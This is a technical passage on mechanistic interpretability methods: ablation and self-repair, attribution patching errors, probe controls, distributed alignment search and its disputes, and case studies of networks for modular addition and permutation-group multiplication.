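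Some of the repair involves no head or MLP at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, ablating it makes the stream smaller, $S$ falls to $S'$, and every remaining contribution counts for more. When nothing else responds, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

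With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 1.0 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1.0, so a 2 per cent change in the scale hides 28 per cent of the effect. The same change hides only 5 per cent when the measure is a logit difference of 3.5, because the boost is proportional to the quantity measured. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair they saw. Part of the rest comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract earlier outputs and do so less when those outputs are missing. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt.

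The result also depends on the kind of ablation. Among the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91 per cent under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in the last layer, where only the normalisation can respond, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

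Self-repair also hides the later components, because ablating one of them alone has little effect while the main component still works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes ablating the main components first, then scoring every remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows. In GPT-2 Small, ordinary ablation ranked a known backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The conditional score raised this to 94 per cent. However, the method requires knowing the main components beforehand.

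### Gradient estimates of patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt. That is 144 runs per sentence for the heads of GPT-2 Small and 1,024 for those of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, before anyone looks at single neurons. Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients. If patching would change an activation $a$ by $\delta$, and $M$ is the output score, then the estimate is

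$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly to changes from its current state, so it fails where the response is nonlinear, as in attention. For example, a head choosing between two tokens, with an attention score 5 higher for the first, puts 99.3 per cent of its attention on the first. A patch that lowers the difference from 5 to −5 reduces this to 0.7 per cent, a change of −0.987 in the attention weight. But the slope of the softmax at 5 is only 0.0066, so the estimated change is −10 × 0.0066, or −0.066, about a fifteenth of the true change.

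Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found errors of this sort in real circuits. Over 50 IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, exact patching gave head 4.11 an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching gave it 0.174, an underestimate by a factor of 4.4, and ranked it 27th. Anyone building a circuit from the top 20 estimates would have left it out. (Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head. Their labels need some care, since they also describe 9.9 as a negative name mover and 10.7 as a name mover, the reverse of the 2022 account. The measured effects don't depend on the labels.)

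The remedy they propose is to add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{2} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the two-token example, this moves the estimate from −0.066 to −0.39, still less than half the true change. It moved head 4.11 in much the same way, to 0.404 and 12th place. Splitting the patch into several smaller steps usually does better. With five steps, the average error on the five most important heads fell from 18 to 3 per cent of the range of true effects for IOI in GPT-2 Small. For factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B it fell only from 52 to 41 per cent. And on IOI in Pythia-410M, a correction in a single step more than doubled the error, from 22 to 47 per cent.

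Most of the curvature lies in the rest of the network, not in the patched component. For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature that mattered, so looking at the component alone doesn't show whether an estimate is reliable. They suggest dividing the second-order term by the first-order estimate and distrusting the estimate for any component where the ratio exceeds 0.3. Head 4.11 had a ratio of 1.32. In a test on Pythia-410M, this rule caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of those it flagged were off by that much.

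Averaging attribution patching estimates over more prompts does not remove their errors, because the estimates for the same components tend to be wrong in the same direction each time. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in a GPT-2 example. Its method patches a few prompts exactly, learns each component's typical error, and subtracts that error from the estimates for other prompts. On factual prompts, this cut the error in the average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. Attribution patching is useful for deciding which heads to patch, but for a claim about one particular head, exact patching takes so little compute that an estimate is hard to justify.

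### What to report with an ablation

"Ablating the head reduces performance by 9 per cent" is too vague to compare with other results. A usable report of the invented example above would read: "We replaced the head's output at the last token with its mean over 1,000 IOI sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.5 to 3.2 when later components could respond, and to 2.5 when we held them fixed. Ablating ten other heads from the same layer, one at a time, changed the logit difference by less than 0.1. Ablating the original head did not change the loss on ordinary text."

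Comparing ablation results requires knowing the token position, because a head may do one thing at the second "John" and another at the end of the sentence. It also requires knowing the dataset used to compute the mean, which determines what information the ablation leaves in place. The output measure matters too, because a head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally makes both names more probable but has no effect on their logit difference. A patching result should also include the direction, the matched input, and whether the effect is exact or a gradient estimate. The report should give the spread over prompts as well, because self-repair varies so much.

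These details let a reader choose which figure to compare with the other evidence. The OV table and the attention weights predict what a head writes directly to the logits, so the comparable figure is the loss of 1.0 with later components fixed. Comparing them with the 0.3 would suggest a contradiction where there is none.

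## What probes and interchange interventions show about a component

An ablation leaves open what information a component carries, so researchers turn to probes. To train one, they run the model on many inputs, record the component's activation $h$ each time, and fit a predictor of some label to these records. A linear probe gives the possible labels the probabilities

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(A h + b)$$

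Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, $A$ and $b$, not the network. With two labels, the probe is equivalent to one direction in activation space and a threshold along it.

### Controls for a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The probes were about 97 per cent accurate, but a probe can do well on this task by recognising the word and memorising its usual tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb regardless of its role in the sentence.

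To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A word had the same tag wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so the probe has to memorize them. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
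|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the large one could have done nearly as well by memorizing. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer. Low selectivity does not show that the information is missing, and Barez and colleagues treat it as inconclusive.

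Two papers criticize selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorization in a way that the real task does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control's random tags fell substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so accuracy on the control depends on the activations as well as the probe.

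Random labels are therefore more useful as a control if they preserve the shortcut one suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes could be predicting success from a state's position alone. Its control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

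Besides using random labels, a researcher should train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model to see how much training added, because even a network with random weights preserves much information about its input. The test sentences should also use different names and templates from the training sentences. Otherwise, a probe for the subject of an IOI sentence may have learned something specific to the training sentences, such as that they mention a store.

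The last comparison is with a linear probe on the input tokens. In an IOI sentence, such a probe can read the subject's name from the second clause. Recovering this name from a head's output therefore shows that the head carries the name, but not that the model has computed anything. Determining whether the subject was the first or second name in the sentence requires comparing two names. With balanced names, logistic regression on the tokens does no better than chance at this, for the same reason that it failed on the four corners of the square. If a linear probe can recover the subject's position from a head's output, the model has probably already made the comparison.

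A probe with a hidden layer could make the comparison itself. More generally, Hewitt and Liang state that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A probe with a hidden layer is still useful as a check on a linear one. In one transformer layer studied in *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe scored 96.1 per cent and a probe with one hidden layer scored 96.9, so the linear probe had missed very little.

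Even if a probe passes all these checks, the model may not use the information, and the probe's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the effect of an ablation.

### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention tests for use by swapping part of an activation between two inputs. The most common way to find the right part is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proceeds as follows:

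1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task and has at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose a place in the network where the variable might be, and a number of dimensions for it. (A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions.)
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. In the base run, replace the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part from the source run, and let the network finish.
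4. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if its variable had the value from the source input.
5. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, without changing the network's weights.
6. Repeat the swap on new pairs and report the share of matching answers, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the swap is

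$$h' = h_b + V V^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

and over $n$ pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{network's answer}_i = \text{algorithm's answer}_i\right]$$

where both answers are the ones after the swap.

A simple algorithm for the IOI task first determines whether the subject is the first or the second name, then outputs the other name. In the base sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject is the second name, so the algorithm outputs the first, "Mary". In the source sentence, "When Alice and Tom went to the park, Alice threw a ball to", the subject is the first name. If we replace the base's value for the subject's position with the source's, the algorithm treats "Mary" as the subject and outputs "John".

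Suppose the base activation has a coordinate of −3 along a direction $v$ and the source activation has +3. The swap adds $6v$ to the base activation and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If the network then outputs "John", the swap counts as a match. If it still outputs "Mary", the swap did too little. If it outputs "Tom", the direction probably encodes the name of the answer rather than the position of the subject.

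Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret without its baseline. When the base and source inputs have the same value for the variable being tested, the algorithm predicts no change, so even a useless direction gets the pair right. Such a direction scores about 50 per cent if half the pairs are like this, and about zero if none are.

Geiger and colleagues use a network with two hidden neurons to show why one should search for a subspace rather than only swapping neurons. The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if the resulting activations sum to more than 1.8, which happens when both inputs are 1. The input (0, 1) gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron held the first input, copying its activation from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 +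 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". If one instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate, and rotates back, the activations become (0.60, 1.28). Their sum is 1.88 and the output changes to "true", so the network does represent the first input, but across both neurons.

The same happened in a trained network. Its task was to say whether two pairs of objects were alike in that both pairs matched or neither did. For an algorithm that checks each pair separately, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the first layer, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60, with chance at about 50. (These figures come from the pairs on which the researchers trained the subspace.)

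A component can be mislabelled even when the IIA is perfect. Geiger and colleagues also studied the language model BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. A subspace in layer 9 matched the variable "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 100 per cent. But the researchers could split this subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of 98 per cent. The subspace therefore represented the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs, the corresponding split failed, with an IIA of 51 per cent.

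A successful swap provides both representational and causal evidence, but the two are not independent. Both come from the same subspace, which the search chose for its effect on the output, so if the search exploited an accident of the network, both are wrong. A more independent check would be to train a probe without using the model's output and see whether it finds the same direction, or to test whether the later heads' weights read from that direction.

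### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use. Their construction combines two perpendicular directions. The first, $v_{\text{disc}}$, is disconnected: the activation along it differs between the two inputs, but all later weights ignore it. The second, $v_{\text{dorm}}$, is dormant: it could change the output, but the activation along it is the same for both inputs. Swapping along either one alone does nothing. The mixture is

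$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}\right)$$

If the source and base activations differ by $d$ along $v_{\text{disc}}$, swapping along $v$ gives

$$h' = h_b + \frac{d}{2}\left(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}\right)$$

The inputs' activations differ along the disconnected direction, and the swap moves the activation along the dormant direction by half that difference, which changes the output.

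For example, a network with three hidden units could turn an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit doesn't affect the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal. When the network runs on input 1, an intervention can swap in the value from input 5 along an equal mixture of the first two units. This adds 2, half the difference between the inputs, to each of those units. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the output for input 5 even though the swap didn't change the third unit.

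Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to search the last token's activations for the position of the subject's name, once in the MLP layer at depth 8 and once in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the IOI task. The prompts in each pair differed in the order of the names, so a swap that has no effect has an IIA of zero. If the logit difference falls by more than 100 per cent, the model gives the wrong name the higher logit on average.

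| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference (%) | IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, minus the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, minus the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

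Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly helped the model get the right answer. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the direction's effect, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the effect shows little about what the layer learned.

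The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and the weights also support it. About 91 per cent of its length lies in the 192 dimensions that the name movers' queries read, compared with about half for a random direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first applied the test to the three-unit network, where Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the faithful direction. After they removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, swapping 5 into 1 raised the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would wrongly reject the faithful direction. However, Wu and colleagues did not rescale the remaining vector to unit length, as the definition of a swap requires. They thought rescaling would make the result worse, but it gives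 an output of exactly 5, because the remaining vector points along the output weights (0, 2, 1). The "illusory" direction gives the same result because the network has only one output, so the test can't distinguish them.

Their more general point, which does not depend on this calculation, is that even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, because activations normally vary in some directions that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, since rotating the hidden units can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They also concede that the MLP layer could contain two real position signals that cancel out, which would explain why swapping the whole activation has so little effect. They think this is unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP layer between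 two communicating heads.

Wu and colleagues also argued that an IIA of 4 per cent is a failure to find anything, and that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a job, so one of them may matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results give this some support. When they searched each head in layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of zero, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10, but the output of the whole attention layer reached about 48 per cent. A low IIA is therefore only weak evidence that a single head plays no part.

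Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions for factual recall, but they trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a direction trained this way only has to make the model return the source's answer, and would probably not work on other facts. This objection is a good reason to discount the factual recall experiment, but it doesn't apply to the IOI result.

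The two groups hardly disagree about the component itself. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main numbers, 70 per cent for the residual stream and 4 per cent for the MLP layer, and concluded that the MLP activations carry almost no information about name position. Neither group would call this layer a store of name positions. Makelov and colleagues' evidence supports the view that a successful swap does not by itself show that the network normally uses the swapped direction, and that one should also swap the whole component and test the direction without its disconnected part. Wu and colleagues' reply supports treating a large disconnected part as a reason for further tests, not as proof of an illusion.

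### What a high IIA means when the map is unrestricted

DAS looks for variables in linear subspaces, but the definition of an interchange intervention also allows curved ones. One can transform the activation with any invertible function, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this function an alignment map. They proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

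1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. For each base and source, it can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail, though they show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if one ignores rounding.

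Under these assumptions, two rival algorithms for the same task can both reach an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network, so IIA can't distinguish between them. The theorem shows only that such maps exist, not that they can be learned from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks as maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their IOI algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. The maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

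With linear maps, by contrast, IIA rose roughly with the model's own accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model. But linear maps can also find structure that training did not put there. Geiger and colleagues had tried DAS on untrained networks and found nothing in small ones, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

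Flexible probes have the same problem, and some of the same controls help. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low, so the map had not learned a general rule about name order. A high IIA is much better evidence if the map is linear, the test uses new names and templates, and the same search fails on an untrained copy of the network. Even then, other algorithms may fit the same network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows.

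Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that models store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some networks store them non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) acknowledges this for small recurrent networks but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. A linear map is therefore a reasonable default for language models, but a low IIA under a linear map is ambiguous, because the variable may be absent or may be stored in a form the map can't capture.

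## Cases in which the evidence agreed: modular addition and group multiplication

Many of the difficulties with weights, ablations and probes are less severe in a small network trained on a single mathematical task, because researchers can run it on every possible input, multiply out nearly all of its weights, and compare the result with a problem that mathematicians already understand. If combining the three kinds of evidence can establish what any network does, it should do so for a network like this.

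### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorized these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

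Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$ and modulus $p$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding supplies the cosines and sines of $wa$ and $wb$, and the attention and MLP layers combine them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ the logit

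$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

In 3 + 4 modulo 5 with $k = 1$, the angle increases by 72 degrees from each number to the next. The cosine and sine are −0.809 and −0.588 for 3, and 0.309 and −0.951 for 4. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and its sine is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The logits for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2.

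When the modulus is 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores 1.4.

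The weights, activations and ablations all support these five frequencies. In the Fourier transform of the embedding, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciable, and the later layers made little use of the sixth. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits contained just the five, each with a sine and a cosine direction. These ten directions reproduced the weights with an error below 0.55 per cent of their size. The MLP activations along them matched the cosines and sines of $w(a+b)$, as predicted, with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained. Deleting the ten directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73), while deleting everything else halved the loss.

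This agreement is persuasive because the researchers identified the directions from the weights. They did not train a probe to find the sum somewhere in the activations or choose the directions for their effect on the output, as distributed alignment search does, so the evidence from the activations or the ablations could easily have contradicted the evidence from the weights.

The account also led to the discovery that the mechanism had been forming for some 8,000 passes before grokking, which looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did on its training pairs with the five frequencies removed from its logits. Its performance without them began to get worse after about 1,400 passes, so by then it was starting to rely on the circle. The loss on new pairs did not drop until about 9,400 passes, when the network was shedding what it had memorized.

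### The same circle with a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other gave every position the same fixed attention, so its attention layer could only add the two embeddings together. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged their embeddings of the numbers in circles.

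Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm above the Clock. It requires multiplying a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, which attention can do. The network with fixed attention used an algorithm they call the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

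All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, though sometimes on opposite sides of the centre. Modulo 5, for example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 72 degrees and the midpoint for 3 + 4 at 252 degrees, directly opposite. The network has to treat both sides alike and double the midpoint's angle $t$. It can do both by computing $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$, which is close to $\cos 2t$ and doesn't change when $t$ moves by half a turn. An MLP layer can easily compute these absolute values.

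The price is that the logits depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Three sums modulo 5 that all equal 2 show the difference:

| Sum | Clock's logit for 2 | Pizza's logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

A probe for either input number would succeed on both networks, and deleting a circle that the network uses would damage both. To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues needed quantities for which the two formulas predict different values, such as "distance irrelevance". This is the spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm. The network with fixed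 attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one scored 0.85.

The other measure compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients should be the same. In the Clock algorithm, the gradient for $a$ depends on $b$ and the gradient for $b$ depends on $a$, so they generally differ. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the ordinary network.

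An ablation also distinguished the network with fixed attention from the ordinary one once the researchers looked at which answers were wrong. They kept one circle of the embedding and deleted the rest. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, where their midpoint lies close to the circle's centre, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because the circles compensate for one another's failures at particular differences.

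For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits from a single circle, but the Clock formula still explained 75 per cent. Even for a perfect Pizza, the Clock formula would explain $8/\pi^2$, or 81 per cent, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative. A fit of 80 per cent could therefore show only that the network adds on a circle. Nanda and colleagues' figures of 93 to 98 per cent are higher than a Pizza would produce, so their account of their own network remains sound, but it does not extend to every network with circular embeddings.

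Knowing the architecture isn't enough to tell which algorithm a network uses either. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Yet after several attempts they also obtained a Pizza from a wide network with full attention. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers did not explain those.

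Later work has found waves of this kind in more architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small number of frequencies in networks that read their input one step at a time, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how two-layer networks use such features and why training reliably produces them. These findings don't establish that the networks run the same algorithm, because, as the Pizza illustrates, different algorithms can use the same waves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm covers the task. That need not conflict with Zhong and colleagues, since two different procedures can both be instances of one abstract algorithm. But predicting which sums fail after an ablation requires knowing which of the two procedures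 a network uses.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Shuffling five objects twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. The 120 possible shuffles, or permutations, together with the rule for combining them, form the group $S_5$. In the group multiplication task, a network receives two permutations and has to name the one they combine to. As *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out, the test pairs are new combinations of permutations seen in training, so the network can pass only by learning the rule.

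In 2023, two teams studied the same kind of network on this task, one with a single hidden layer, and published different algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, started from the fact that one can write each permutation $g$ as a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying the matrices combines the permutations. Mathematicians call such a scheme a representation, and the smallest schemes, from which all others are built, irreducible representations. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the logit

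$$\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $abc^{-1}$ leaves everything in place, which means that $c = ab$. In the "standard" representation of $S_5$, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, the trace is the number of objects left in place minus one. The right answer therefore gets 4, and an answer that is wrong by one swap gets 2. Modular addition is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

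Chughtai and colleagues had all three kinds of evidence. The embedding weights used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 16 for the entries of the standard matrix and one for the "sign" representation, a single number that records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The researchers could extract the product $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden activations. The traces of the standard and sign representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Ablating the parts that the algorithm needs destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

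Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) set out to build on this work in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found that the values each neuron receives from the two inputs are nearly constant over certain sets of permutations, called cosets. A typical coset consists of all the permutations that move the object in one given slot to another given slot.

One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether the combined shuffle moves the object in slot 5 to slot 1. The earlier shuffle moves that object to some slot $m$, and the later shuffle fills slot 1 from some slot $n$. The object ends up in slot 1 exactly when $m = n$. The neuron has a value for each slot, say 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for slots 1 to 5, and subtracts the value of $m$ from the value of $n$. If both are slot 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron does not fire. If $m$ is slot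 2 and $n$ is slot 1, the result is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out every permutation that moves slot 5 to slot 1. If $m$ is slot 2 and $n$ is slot 4, the result is −4, which the neuron's ReLU activation function turns into zero, so other neurons have to cover that case. There are 25 combinations of starting slot and final slot, and knowing which of them hold identifies the permutation.

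Stander and colleagues supported this with evidence from the unembedding weights and a series of causal tests. By early 2024 there were two accounts of the same network, each with evidence from several sources, and each team said it had completely reverse-engineered the network.

### What both accounts missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly, but that neither had a precise picture of how the neurons worked together. (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues are not the group that replied to Makelov and colleagues.)

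The missing observation concerns a small set of vectors. Each of the 120 standard matrices shuffles the same five vectors, which are evenly spaced in four dimensions. Every neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. For input permutations $x$ and $y$, with $y$ applied first, such a circuit gives a candidate answer $z$ the logit

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(z)\, b'\ \text{ReLU}\!\left[b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\right]$$

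where $b$ and $b'$ run over the five vectors and $a$ is a single direction that all the neurons share. Values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five vectors along $a$.

The formula also fixes the output weights. When the neuron for "slot 5 to slot 1" fires, it lowers the logit of every permutation that makes this move by 0.8 times its activation and raises all other logits by 0.2 times its activation. With the values above, the activations of the 25 neurons add up to 40 for any two inputs. The neurons that would lower the right answer's logit are all inactive, so that logit is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Inserting an extra swap of slots 1 and 2 between the two shuffles produces a wrong answer with a logit of 6, and an extra swap of slots 1 and 5 produces one with a logit of 0. These logits are the same for all inputs because the formula depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$.

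The coset account requires the five values to differ but leaves open by how much. If the first two were 4 and 3.9, the wrong answer with slots 1 and 2 swapped would score only 0.1 below the right one, and a slight imperfection elsewhere could reverse the order. The account by Chughtai and colleagues has a different gap. It describes the hidden layer as multiplying two matrices but doesn't explain how the ReLUs do so.

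The new account also explains an earlier finding by Chughtai and colleagues, that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The other representation needs at least ten vectors instead of five, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

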